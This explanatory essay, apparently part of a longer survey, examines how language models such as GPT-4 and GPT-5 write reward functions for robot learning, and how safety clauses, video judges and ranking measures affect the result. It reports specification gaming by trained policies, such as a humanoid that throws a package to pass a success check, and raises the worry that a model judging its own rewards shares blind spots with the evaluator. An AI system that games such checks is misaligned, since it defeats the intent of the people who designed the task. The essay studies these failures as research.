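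Contact force seems the most natural choice, but a model may not use it unless something in the task calls for it. Zeng and colleagues' prompt listed the force at the robot's gripper among the available observations. Neither the drawer reward nor the chair reward used it, although both tasks involve pushing or pulling furniture. Neither task description asked for gentleness, so these rewards show only what GPT-4 left out without such a request.

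The penalty in the scissors reward is meant to make the opening smooth, but it instead measures how fast the scissors move and turn. A slow, jerky opening could therefore score better than a quick, smooth one. Measuring jerkiness would require comparing the scissors' current velocity with their previous velocity, and the reward function receives only the current observation. This makes speed much easier to penalise than sudden changes in speed.

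Even when a reward measures the right quantity, someone has to choose a threshold. *Cross-modality Force and Language Embeddings for Natural Human-Robot Communication* (2025) reports that a phrase such as "gently left" could mean very different patterns of force to different people. A single threshold in a reward would therefore not suit all of them.

*Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) describes a robot that people can correct by voice while it touches them. The designers prompt a language model to turn words such as "gentler" into a multiplier on the current setting. The multiplier is one half unless the wording suggests a larger or smaller change. This default comes from the designers rather than the model, and the person can ask again if it is wrong. The method adjusts a robot that is already moving and doesn't write a reward. A model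 writing a reward before training has no current setting to scale, so it has to use an absolute limit or weight.

### "Naturally"

An unnatural gait is easy to recognise on video, but the usual measurements can fail to detect it. In one set of experiments by Atasever and colleagues, the prompt didn't specify a gait. Two of the resulting policies reached every commanded speed without falling, one trained on GPT-5.5's formal requirements and the other on reward code that GPT-5.5 wrote in the style of Text2Reward. Both used a bounding motion at all speeds. At 0.3 metres per second, a slow walk, the robot still moved its legs rapidly and bounced up and down. The researchers called the motion "visibly unnatural and undesirable", despite its 100% success rate.

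Energy use might seem a good stand-in for naturalness, since a bouncing robot should waste energy. Atasever and colleagues measured the cost of transport, the energy used divided by the robot's weight and the distance it travels. The results at 0.3 metres per second were as follows.

| Policy | Cost of transport | Gait |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trained for low speeds | 0.92 | Intended walking trot |
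| Text2Reward-style code, no gait prescribed | 0.91 | Rapid and bouncing |
| GPT-5.5's requirements, no gait prescribed | 1.16 | Rapid and bouncing |
| Requirements written by people, gait prescribed | 2.10 | Intended walking trot |

The expert and one of the bouncing robots used almost the same energy. The robot trained on human-written requirements had the intended gait but used more than twice as much. A reward that penalised energy alone would therefore have done little to favour the natural gait, at least among these policies.

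The researchers then wrote a more detailed prompt that named a gait for each range of speeds: a walking trot up to 0.7 metres per second, a trot up to 1.7 and a bound above that. They based these boundaries on a formula from the study of animal movement that relates speed to leg length. The extra detail helped unevenly. With GPT-5.5's requirements, the robot showed the intended gait at the five lowest test speeds but failed to keep up with commands of 1.9 metres per second and above. With Qwen 3.6's, it kept up at every speed but used the wrong gait at those five speeds.

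In these experiments, longer windows often made training worse, even though gait is a pattern over time. With Qwen 3.6's gait requirements, the success rate fell from 100% with a window of one time step to 27.8% with a window of 30 (0.6 seconds). The reward depends on the worst moment in the window, so one bad time step keeps lowering it after the robot has recovered. Atasever and colleagues suggest that this makes it harder to trace the lower reward to the action that caused it.

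What counts as "natural" movement is less clear for a robot with an unusual body. *MimicAgent* (2026) reports that generated rewards often fail to follow natural-language guidance accurately, particularly for wheeled four-legged robots. Instead, it has the language model write code for a rough reference motion, which the robot learns to imitate. A person can look at the motion before training and judge whether it seems natural, without finding a variable that measures naturalness.

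### How consistent the defaults are

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for rewards that would train an agent to race in Gran Turismo 7, a game built on a realistic driving simulator. They gave the model a single, deliberately vague description, in which the agent had to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They then sorted the components of 200 generated rewards into categories.

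| Component | Share of rewards |
|---|---|
| Avoiding collisions | 100% |
| Staying within the track boundary | 100% |
| Making progress along the track | 100% |
| Driving smoothly | 91% |
| Overtaking without a collision | 59% |
| Gaining places | 58.5% |
| Staying near the centreline | 55% |
| Not overtaking while off the track | 3.5% |

The description doesn't mention smooth driving, yet nearly all the rewards included it. The set-up may have made this easier than in the scissors task, because each reward function received both the current and the previous observation and could compare them. The prompt probably helped with the track boundary too, since it stated that a car is out of bounds when any of its tyres leaves the racing area.

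These 200 rewards were not independent samples. They came from ten search runs of four rounds each, and from the second round on, GPT-4o revised the previous winner in response to a researcher's comments. A component that appeared early in a run could easily carry over into all the later rewards in that run.

GPT-4o's rewards had much the same components, and most of the variation was in their weights. The researchers compared all the rewards with one of the best and found that, after they adjusted the weights, the average correlation was nearly 1. Retuning the weights of two poorly performing rewards improved the agents' finishing positions, though one of the retuned agents also collided more.

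GPT-4o's interpretation of good sportsmanship was less reliable without human comments. The researchers measured sportsmanship by time spent touching other cars and time spent off the track, and set limits based on GT Sophy, an expert-designed racing agent. All ten final agents stayed within the limits when humans wrote the comments, but only three did when a language model wrote them. Ten people who knew the game didn't fully agree about good racing either. When they compared pairs of agents against the same description, they agreed 78.54% of the time.

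The Gran Turismo count covers only one model. *R²E* (2026) compares three newer ones and finds that they approach reward design differently. Qwen3.7-Max starts from reliable signals in the environment and builds terms around them. DeepSeek-v4-pro starts by breaking the task into intuitive behaviours, while GPT-5.6 Sol first identifies designs that are likely to make training fail. The comparison did not cover how the models interpret particular words, but if these habits carry over to vague ones, the list of available variables might affect how Qwen interprets "gently" more than it affects DeepSeek.

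A direct test would sample many rewards for one vague word from several models and train policies on them. It would also have to separate differences between the rewards from luck in training. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the decomposition:

Var(J) = Var_f(E[R | f]) + E_f(Var[R | f])

Here J is the performance of a policy trained on a generated reward f, and R is the result of a single training run. Var_f(E[R | f]) measures how much the average result differs between rewards, and E_f(Var[R | f]) measures how much results vary between training runs on the same reward. Estimating both requires several training runs per reward, but Eureka's search trains only once per candidate. Comparing the code alone would take less compute, but it wouldn't show which differences change the agent's behaviour.

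## Adding safety and realism clauses to the prompt

Designers can ask for behaviour they want that a model's defaults leave out. A safety clause is a passage in the task description that requests safe, smooth or physically realistic behaviour on top of the task itself. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests such clauses in the most detail. It describes a three-stage system of the same name that trains robots in simulation with GPT-4's help and then runs them in the real world.

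1. GPT-4 reads the task description, the safety clause and the simulator's code, and the Eureka loop searches for a good reward. This stage also produces a first policy.
2. The system tests that policy in altered simulations. It changes one physical property at a time, such as friction or the robot's mass, and records the lowest and highest values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 receives these limits and decides which properties to vary during the final training, and how widely. Varying the physics in this way is called domain randomization. A policy that has coped with many versions of the physics has a better chance of coping with the real one.

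The researchers had GPT-4 propose 16 sets of ranges and trained policies on all of them with the same reward. The policies then ran on the real robot without further training.

### Why simulation favours overexerted motors

Eureka treats the simulator as the place where the robot will work. Ma and colleagues point out that a policy can often raise its score there by overexerting the motors or moving unnaturally. A simulated motor doesn't overheat or wear out unless the simulator models heat and wear, so running it at its limit does no damage.

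This also affects which rewards the search keeps. Suppose one candidate reward penalises torque, the turning force at each joint, and another doesn't. The robot trained with the penalty may run a little slower. If the success score measures only speed, the search selects the reward without the penalty, and GPT-4 revises that one next. Over several rounds, this can remove the terms that would have protected the hardware.

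An engineer could instead let the search finish and add penalties to the winning reward. Ma and colleagues argue against this because someone would have to define the penalties by hand, and they would be added without regard to the terms already in the reward. If a penalty is too large, the robot may become so cautious that it no longer does the task. With a clause in the prompt, GPT-4 writes all the terms together and the search tests them together. The researchers hypothesise that this lets the model balance the terms "naturally". Their experiments compare rewards written with and without the clause but don't include one with penalties added afterwards, so this hypothesis remains untested.

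### What the running clause specifies

The main task was to make the Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, run forward at exactly 2 metres per second. The researchers added a clause telling GPT-4 that the policy would run in the real world and should be "as steady and stable as possible". The clause also specified that the torso should stay level and near a height of 0.34 metres, and that the legs should move smoothly and avoid their joint limits. For comparison, they ran the search again with only the sentence about running at 2 metres per second.

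The table compares the two generated rewards with the human-written reward for the same robot. In the formulas, e is the error in speed, h the error in torso height in metres, o the tilt error, d the size of the change in the robot's action since the previous step, and ω the torso's angular velocity. The human-written reward measures tilt slightly differently, but the two measures are nearly equal for small angles.

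| Requirement | Human-written | GPT-4 with the clause | GPT-4 without the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target speed | 0.02 × exp(−e²/0.25) | exp(−e) | exp(−e²/2) |
| Torso height | −0.6h² | exp(−5h) | None |
| Level torso | −0.1o² | exp(−5o) | None |
| Joint limits | −0.2 × distance past the limits | 1 if all joints are within limits, otherwise 0 | None |
| Smooth actions | −0.0002d² | exp(−0.1d) | −0.25d |
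| Little rotation | Separate terms for tilting and turning | None | −0.25ω |
| How the terms combine | Added | Multiplied | Added |

Each of the four specific requirements in the clause became one term in the generated reward, and all four were already in the human-written reward. The clause therefore supplied engineering knowledge, such as that a running robot should keep its torso level and that 0.34 metres is a suitable height for this one. GPT-4 wrote the formulas, set the weights and multiplied the terms together.

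The human-written reward has 12 terms. Several of them, including penalties for collisions, vertical bouncing and torque, appear in neither the clause nor the reward GPT-4 wrote from it. The missing torque penalty is odd, because it is the paper's example of a safety term that a search in simulation tends to drop.

Without the safety clause, GPT-4 still penalised abrupt actions and rotation, much as GPT-4o added smooth driving to its racing rewards without being asked. But GPT-4 left out posture and joint limits. This omission also suggests that it wasn't simply reproducing the publicly available human-written reward.

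### A worked comparison of two gaits

Suppose the robot can run at 2 metres per second with either of two gaits. In the first, the torso is level and at the right height. In the second, it is 10 centimetres too low and has a tilt error of 0.2, a lean of about 11 degrees. Both gaits have an action change of 1 and an angular velocity of 0.4.

The reward written without the clause gives both gaits the same value:

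1 − 0.25 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.65

Neither height nor tilt appears in the formula. Angular velocity can't substitute for tilt because it measures how fast the torso is turning. A robot that leans at a constant angle has an angular velocity of zero, however far it leans.

The reward written with the clause is exp(−0.1) = 0.905 for the upright gait and exp(−0.5) × exp(−1) × exp(−0.1) = 0.202 for the low, tilted one. The last row of the table adds an upright robot that moves at only 0.5 metres per second.

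| Gait | Speed (m/s) | Reward without the clause | Reward with the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.905 |
| Low and tilted | 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.202 |
| Upright but slow | 0.5 | −0.03 | 0.202 |

With the clause in the prompt, the slow, upright gait and the fast, tilted one earn the same reward. This tie depends on weights in the product, which become visible when we take its logarithm. As long as the joints stay within their limits, the logarithm of the reward is −(e + 5h + 5o + 0.1d), so one centimetre of height error lowers the reward as much as 0.05 metres per second of speed error. The clause mentioned height, but GPT-4 chose how heavily to weight it against speed.

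The human-written reward penalizes bad posture less. For the low, tilted gait, its height and tilt penalties total about 0.010, half the reward for holding the target speed exactly.

### Results on the real robot

Without the clause, the robot ran faster in simulation, at 1.83 metres per second compared with 1.70, but it dragged three feet and its hip along the ground. The real robot, running the same policy, fell on its face at the starting line. The table lists the real-world results on a 5-metre track, with standard deviations after the ±.

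| Reward | Domain randomization | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the clause (plain Eureka) | None | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| With the clause | None | 1.21 ± 0.39 | 4.17 ± 1.04 |
| With the clause | Designed by people | 1.35 ± 0.16 | 4.83 ± 0.29 |
| With the clause | GPT-4, average of 16 sets | 1.66 ± 0.25 | 4.64 ± 0.78 |
| With the clause | GPT-4, best set | 1.83 ± 0.07 | 5.00 ± 0.00 |
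| Written by people | Designed by people | 1.32 ± 0.44 | 4.17 ± 1.57 |

Comparing the full system with plain Eureka (1.66 against 0) exaggerates the effect of the clause, because plain Eureka also lacked domain randomization. The first two rows give a fairer comparison because they differ only in the reward, and the gap between them is still large, from 0 to 1.21 metres per second. The dragging gait also makes the explanation plausible, since a robot that drags its hip has a low torso and would lose most of its reward under the other formula.

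The comparison covers only one task, with one final reward for each version of the prompt, although separate searches with the same prompt can end in different rewards. Repeating the whole search several times with and without the clause would show how often GPT-4 omits posture by default. The experiment also removed the clause's general request for steadiness together with its list of specific requirements, so it can't show whether "steady and stable" would have been enough without the 0.34 metres and the rest of the list.

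The results also suggest that the generated reward worked about as well as the human-written one in the real world. When both used the randomization designed by people, they reached 1.35 and 1.32 metres per second, a difference well within the noise. Most of the full system's lead over the human design therefore seems to come from GPT-4's choice of what to randomize. The human-written reward normally comes with a schedule that gradually raises the target speed during training, and in simulation it made little progress without one. The generated reward needed no schedule and performed better.

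A reward with safety terms didn't guarantee safe behaviour. In two further experiments, Ma and colleagues kept the reward written with the clause but gave GPT-4 either no ranges for the physical properties or very wide ones. In each experiment, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, even though the reward included the smoothness term. Many immediately triggered the cut-out that protects the motors. In another variant, the final training used the full ranges from the second stage, and the robot's hip motors exerted more torque than they did with GPT-4's narrower ranges. The reward had no torque term to discourage this directly.

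### Requests that left no direct trace

In the second task, a robot hand with 16 joints had to turn a cube as many times as possible in 20 seconds. The prompt again included requests about how to do the task. The table matches these requests with the terms in the final reward.

| Request in the prompt | Term in the final reward |
|---|---|
| Rotate the cube as many times as possible | A bonus that rises with rotation speed |
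| Keep the cube's linear velocity near zero | −3 × the cube's speed |
| Do not let the cube fall | −5 when the cube is below a set height |
| Keep the fingers near their initial position | −0.2 × the distance from that position |
| Be smooth and steady | None for the hand's movements |
| Turn at around 0.25 radians per second, though faster is acceptable | The bonus grows more and more slowly above 0.25 |

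The reward function takes neither the hand's actions nor its torques as input, so it can't directly measure whether the fingers move smoothly. It may still encourage some smoothness indirectly, because a sudden finger movement could knock the cube and raise its speed. The human-written reward for this task penalised the motors' torque and work. The generated code also defines a weight of −2.5 for an angular-velocity penalty but never uses it, so a reader who skimmed the constants at the top could think the penalty was applied.

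The prompt gives safety as the reason for the 0.25 radians per second figure, but Ma and colleagues explain elsewhere that they limited the speed because the simulator sometimes produced extreme velocity measurements. They also say the policy was not explicitly rewarded for turning faster than 0.25, which doesn't match the printed code. In the code, the prompt's "It's okay if it rotates faster" became a reward for rotating faster, with a bonus of about 0.78 at 1 radian per second, roughly three times the bonus at 0.25.

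On the real hand, the best policy turned the cube 9.39 radians in 20 seconds, about one and a half turns, compared with 3.24 radians for the human design. It averaged 0.47 radians per second, nearly double the suggested speed. The best policy and the human design both held the cube for the full 20 seconds, but the average across GPT-4's 16 configurations was 16.29 seconds. There was no run without the clause, so these results don't show what the clause contributed.

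The third task was to balance the Go1 on a yoga ball, for which no human-written reward existed. The clause for this task was less specific about posture and put more emphasis on safety. It told GPT-4 to put safety, robustness and feasibility ahead of performance and to penalise jittery or fast actions that might burn out the motors. It also told GPT-4 to give any torque term a weight near 0.00001, because torque values in this simulator are large. GPT-4's final reward had no torque term. It had terms for the robot's height and for keeping the feet near the top of the ball, and penalties on large actions and on changes in the action.

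The instruction in the prompt was to keep the weights of such penalties small, with no definition of "small". In a published example of the search, GPT-4 first gave the penalty on action changes a weight of 0.1, then raised it to 0.5 after reading the training record. The weight in the final reward is 1. To estimate the effect of the first increase, we can divide the recorded penalty by its weight and by the length of the attempt, which gives the average action change per step.

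| Weight of the penalty | Average action change at the start of training | Average action change at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

The robot became jerkier during training in both cases, but much less so with the larger penalty weight. With that weight, it also stayed on the ball about four times as long. GPT-4 had changed the height term in the same revision, so the penalty may not account for all of the improvement. Still, following the instruction to keep the penalty small might have produced a jerkier robot.

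In the lab, the real robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, with a person holding a horizontal leash to keep it within a safe radius. Outdoors, with limits on its speed, it kept going for over four minutes. As with the cube, there was no comparison with a reward written without the clause.

None of the three success scores contains a term for the safety requests. The running score depends only on speed, and the ball score only on how long the attempt lasts. The cube score depends on rotation speed and stops increasing at 0.25 radians per second. At their average simulated speeds, the dragging robot would score about 0.89 per step for running and the robot with the level torso about 0.70, so the reward that produced the dragging gait would rank higher.

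### Penalties added afterwards

In a 2025 project for a Stanford course, two students tried the alternative that Ma and colleagues had rejected. They used GPT-4o to generate rewards for two simulated robot-arm tasks: picking up an object and moving it to a target, and sliding an object across a table. They then subtracted penalties for large actions, abrupt changes in the action and signs of rough handling, such as dropping the object. Each penalty was zero up to a threshold and then grew with the square of the excess. A single weight scaled all the penalties.

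| Weight of the added penalties | Pick-and-place success | Sliding success |
|---|---|---|
| None (Eureka-style reward) | 52% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 47% |
| 1 | 3% | 62% |
| 10 | 3% | 0% |

At a weight of 1, the penalties nearly eliminated success at picking up the object but barely changed success at sliding it. The students suggest that gripping and lifting require repeated contact and corrective movements, which the penalties discourage, while sliding an object well already requires smooth motion. On the sliding task, the rate of excessively large actions fell from 11.9% to 2.9%, and the rate of abrupt changes fell from 14.3% to 4.8%.

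With the penalties, the failed pick-and-place policy's abrupt changes fell from 24.4% to 0.1%, but its excessively large actions rose from 15.5% to 59.2%. The arm apparently learned to push hard and steadily. This is a small student project in simulation, and the sliding results suggest a good deal of noise, since they drop to 47% and then recover to 62% as the weight rises. Even so, the fall from 52% to 3% fits Ma and colleagues' warning about penalties that dominate a reward. The students reported no results for a prompt clause, so the project doesn't show that one would have done better.

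The right weight may also change with the simulator and during training. In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid to walk and tried to reduce its joint acceleration. Changing only the simulator's time interval between physics updates shifted their measure of joint acceleration by a factor of nearly five, so a weight that suited one interval would be far too strong or too weak at another. They also argue that a penalty can be negligible early in training and dominant later, once the robot moves more energetically. A language model that writes a fixed weight into a reward has to choose it before training starts, and the Eureka loop can revise it only between training runs.

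Fu and colleagues instead adjust the penalties at intervals during training, though their evidence for this solution is weaker than their evidence for the problem. Their adjustment module reduced joint acceleration by 29.8% when they tested it on its own. The full system's most striking result, a reduction of 59.5% against an earlier system, came from a single run. Three fresh runs gave a reduction of 7.2%, which was not statistically significant, and the improvement didn't carry over to another simulator or robot.

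They also found that a vision-language model is a poor substitute for an explicit smoothness penalty. Four commercial models scored videos of the humanoid for gait quality and tended to give higher scores to clips with more joint acceleration, with an average correlation of 0.66. A designer who used such scores in place of the word "smoothly" might therefore get a robot that moves more jerkily.

A standard set of penalties can still work across many tasks. *SLAC* (2025), a method for training real robots, uses the same safety reward formula for all its real-robot tasks, penalising large actions, abrupt changes in action, collisions and excessive force. It applies these penalties while the robot learns a general repertoire of movements in simulation. Later training on a particular task selects from that repertoire. This avoids the problem in the students' experiment, where the safety terms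 competed with the reward for gripping an object.

### Tests with newer models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and later systems have produced rewards with more safety terms. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reward with 14 components for a Go1 that has to recover from being pushed. Three of them concern staying upright, which the task requires. Others penalise torque and abrupt actions, so this reward includes the motor protection that DrEureka's running reward lacked.

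More safety terms can also prevent a robot from learning the task. Je-Gal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as MDP Designers*, examined rewards that Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote for simulated walking robots. The code nearly always ran, but none of the ten attempts with the four-legged Ant, and none of the ten with a humanoid, produced a policy that met the criteria for success. In one Ant reward, the main terms were:

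2 × speed × heading × uprightness + 0.8 × uprightness + 0.5 × heading + 0.4 × height

The reward also included penalties for sideways and vertical movement, low height and falling, among other things. If heading, uprightness and height each run from 0 to 1, a robot that stands still in a perfect posture earns 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.7 per step. One that stumbles forward at 1 metre per second, with heading and uprightness at 0.5 and the right height, earns 1.55 before any penalties. Early in training, the robot can hardly move without stumbling, so the reward gives it little incentive to move. Je-Gal and colleagues recommend adding stability terms alongside a direct reward for progress that does not depend on posture.

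DrEureka's running reward also multiplies speed by posture, and the robot still learned to run with it, so multiplication alone does not prevent learning. One difference is that DrEureka's reward has no separate bonuses for good posture. A Go1 that stands without moving earns only exp(−2) = 0.135 per step, compared with 0.905 for running well. The Ant gets most of its early reward from such bonuses, whether or not it moves.

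More detail in the prompt can help or hurt. Je-Gal and colleagues compared a detailed description of the humanoid task with a shorter one that left out precise objectives, constraints and variables relevant to the reward. They counted how many of ten attempts formulated the learning problem correctly, including its reward. Their own system, ARPG, splits the work among several specialised agents.

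| System | Detailed description | Short description |
|---|---|---|
| ARPG | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Codex (GPT-5.2) | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemini-3, single answer | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.2, single answer | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did much better with the short version. The researchers suggest that the short version let it rely on general knowledge about walking, while the longer text added constraints and distractions. ARPG's two results are harder to compare because the runs with the short description used an older model, GPT-5.0. The test also covered more than safety requirements. But the details that the researchers removed are much like those in DrEureka's running clause, and they didn't help most of the systems in this test.

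Requests for a realistic gait have had equally uneven effects. Atasever and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 write reward code directly from their prompt that named a gait for each speed range. The table compares the results with those from their prompt that named no gaits.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | No gait in the prompt | Gaits in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | Keeps up, but with a bouncing gait | Keeps up, with the intended gait |
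| 1.0 to 1.6 | Keeps up | Keeps up, with the wrong gait |
| 1.9 to 2.1 | Keeps up | Ends every attempt early |

The longer prompt fixed the unnatural walk at low speeds, as intended, but it also coincided with a complete failure at high speeds, where the shorter prompt had worked. With Qwen 3.6's formal requirements, by contrast, the robot kept up at high speeds only when the prompt prescribed gaits. Otherwise it failed from 1.6 metres per second upwards.

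## When the success score ignores part of the instruction

A trained robot can lack a quality its designer wanted either because the designer never wrote the requirement down or because the search lost a written requirement before training ended. One way to tell which happened is to show a stranger the task description and a video of the robot. If the stranger can object based on the text alone, the search lost a written requirement.

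A reward can leave out a requirement that the prompt states. DrEureka's clause about a level torso could easily have been lost this way, since the success score for that task measured only speed. A system can still check behaviour against a lost requirement because it is in the prompt, whereas an unwritten one has to come from the designer or from a guess.

### The thrown package

Lee and colleagues used Eureka's method with GPT-5 to train a simulated humanoid. They told GPT-5 that the humanoid should walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target, but the resulting policy threw the package instead.

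The benchmark counts the task as a success when the package is within 0.1 metres of the target, measured along the floor. A throw that lands there passes, because the test does not check how the package arrived.

The feedback to GPT-5 was no better at showing whether the package was thrown. It included the success rate and the mean, minimum and maximum of each reward component, along with a request to revise the reward "to maximize task success". These numbers can reveal a lost requirement only if some component measures it. For example, a component that rewards moving the package closer to the target rises whether the package slides or flies.

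Analyzing the same kind of numbers more closely doesn't necessarily help. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* describes automatic checks on training statistics, one of which flags a reward if the agent collects more than 0.5 on average but succeeds less than 20% of the time. The checks suit tasks such as fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal, where the success score measures nearly everything anyone would want. On one such task, agents trained with rewards revised using these checks succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for agents trained without a generated reward. But a robot that reliably throws the package onto the target would never trigger the check for low success, because its success rate is high.

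### Scoring each part of the instruction from video

Lee and colleagues' own system, the Reward Design Agent (RDA), adds video to the feedback. GPT-5 does all the writing and judging inside the loop.

1. GPT-5 reads the instruction and the environment's code, looks at a picture of the scene, and splits the task into an ordered list of subtasks. The package task has seven.
2. It writes several candidate rewards: four for a tabletop task and eight for a humanoid one. Each is a weighted sum of components based on the subtasks.
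3. The simulator trains a policy on each candidate and records three attempts by each policy.
4. GPT-5 examines images from each attempt, along with the values of the reward components. It scores every subtask 0, 0.5 or 1, describes what the robot did and explains the score.
5. The system averages these scores, and the candidate with the highest average wins the round.
6. GPT-5 can reword one subtask if the old wording contributed to the unwanted behaviour. It then revises the winning reward's code to address the failures it described.

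The fifth step matters as much as the video because it changes which rewards the five-round search keeps. Suppose one humanoid stands up, walks to the package and throws it onto the target, completing three of the seven subtasks and scoring 0.43. Another does everything properly except that it leaves the package just short of the target, and scores 0.86. Eureka would keep the reward that trained the first humanoid, while RDA would keep the one that trained the second.

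In the round that Lee and colleagues publish in detail, the robot leaned its torso against the box and pushed it towards the target. The third subtask was to place both hands on the rear face of the box with firm contact. GPT-5 scored this subtask 0.5, citing a hand-contact component of only 0.14 at one point and 0.25 shortly afterwards. It wrote that the rewards for moving the box had outweighed the reward for contact. It then reworded the subtask to require the robot to keep both palms flat against the rear face while pushing.

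The code changed to match. Each hand has a contact score between 0 and 1, and the reward for hand contact uses the average of the two. The revision also takes the lower of the two scores and multiplies the reward for forward motion by it:

forward reward = (1 − exp(−v)) × min(left, right)

Here v is the box's speed towards the target in metres per second. The contact scores and speeds in the table are invented to show the effect.

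| Behaviour | Speed (m/s) | Left, right contact | Without the contact factor | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push with both hands | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Lean, with one hand on the box | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Throw | 3.0 | 0, 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

Without the factor, throwing earns the most. With it, a robot earns nothing for a package in flight.

The repair introduces a new default interpretation. The code measures contact as each hand's distance from a single point in the middle of the rear face. Hands placed flat on the box 20 centimetres to either side of that point score about 0.36 each, while hands at the point itself score about 0.98 each, so the robot earns nearly three times as much for the same push. The reworded subtask doesn't require the hands to be close together, and the formula doesn't check whether the palms are flat.

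It's also unclear whether the instruction GPT-5 worked from included the two-handed requirement. The paper's short version of the instruction requires only contact, while a longer one in the appendix specifies both hands and smooth, regulated force. If GPT-5 worked from the longer version, RDA recovered a written requirement. If it worked from the short one, GPT-5 added a requirement that the instruction's author may or may not have wanted.

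### Results on sixteen tasks

Instruction alignment measures how closely the trained behaviour matches the wording of the instruction. To estimate it, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate videos of the final policies from 1 (completely incorrect) to 5 (fully correct). Each task received 60 ratings, from three training runs with five videos each and four ratings per video. They then rescaled the averages to between 0 and 1.

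| Tasks | Reward | Instruction alignment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| | Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| | Written by people | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Lee and colleagues attribute the smaller gap on the tabletop tasks to the tasks' shorter length, which makes reward statistics sufficient feedback. The wording of the instructions may also contribute. One tabletop instruction is to pick up a charger and insert it into a receptacle, and success means that the charger is in the receptacle, so the success score leaves out little of the instruction. The humanoid instructions, which the researchers wrote themselves, contain much more about how to do the task.

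In the package task, the robot reached full success within the first two rounds, when its alignment was only 0.30. Over the remaining rounds, alignment rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward. Someone tracking only the success score would have had no reason to continue the search after those first two rounds.

The 0.08 seems inconsistent with the scale the paper describes, because dividing the ratings by 5 would make 0.2 the lowest possible result. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, 0.68 corresponds to a rating of about 3.7, between "partially correct" and "mostly correct". RDA improved the behaviour a good deal, but the robot still didn't fully follow the instruction.

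Lee and colleagues added the parts of the system to Eureka one at a time to see which ones helped, and averaged the results over the package and charger tasks.

| System | Instruction alignment | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| With training resumed from the previous round's best policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| With analysis of recorded attempts as well | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Full RDA, with subtasks | 0.84 | 1.00 |

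Analysing the recordings accounts for nearly all the gain in alignment, while the subtasks mainly improve success. But the analysis step adds new prompts as well as images. Its printed prompt includes an instruction for GPT-5 to look for "unnatural or unintended behavior", with crawling as an example. Eureka's prompts contain no such warning, so some of the gain may come from the added text.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* compared one-shot rewards with revised ones, using prompts that gave the same description of the environment and the same warnings about common failures. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment used no video, so it doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' result, but it shows how much an apparent benefit from feedback can depend on the prompt.

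RDA also needs a lot of compute. A full search for one humanoid task takes 240 to 360 hours of GPU time, and quality depends on the number of candidates. With one candidate per round instead of eight, average alignment on the package and charger tasks fell from 0.84 to 0.46.

### What the video judge can miss

The judge, GPT-5, works from the written instruction, so an unstated wish, such as careful handling of a package that contains glassware, still doesn't count. Because GPT-5 is also asked to look for unnatural behaviour, it may catch some faults that nobody wrote about, such as crawling, but its standard of what is natural may differ from the designer's.

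GPT-5 also wrote the rewards it was judging. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 for the final ratings to reduce this bias, but OpenAI developed both models, and they may make the same mistakes. If both rate a firm shove as gentle, the loop will accept it and the final rating will miss the error. The paper's description of the evaluation includes no human ratings to compare with GPT-4.1's.

Inside the loop, GPT-5 receives both the reward values and the images, and is prompted to support each score with both. The values help when the images are unclear, as they can be about whether a hand is touching a box. But a badly designed reward component can mislead GPT-5. With the contact formula above, a robot whose hands are correctly placed but far apart has a low contact value, which GPT-5 might take as evidence of weak contact.

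### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

People can rank videos according to wishes they have never put into words. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use such rankings to test a reward function directly. Their measure, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, takes pairs of recorded attempts that a person has compared and checks whether the reward puts them in the same order. It uses four counts:

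- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number that only the reward ties.
- Y₀ is the number that only the person ties.

The coefficient is (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)). It is 1 when the two orders agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Calculating it doesn't require training a policy on the reward.

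Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward totals 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above a parked car. Most people would rather stay parked. The reward's ranking differs from theirs on only this one of the six possible pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

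The same calculation works for the package. Suppose a person ranks four attempts from best to worst: a two-handed push, a push with the torso, a throw, and a failure to deliver.

| Reward | Its ranking | P | Q | X₀ | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | First three tied, then failure | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 |
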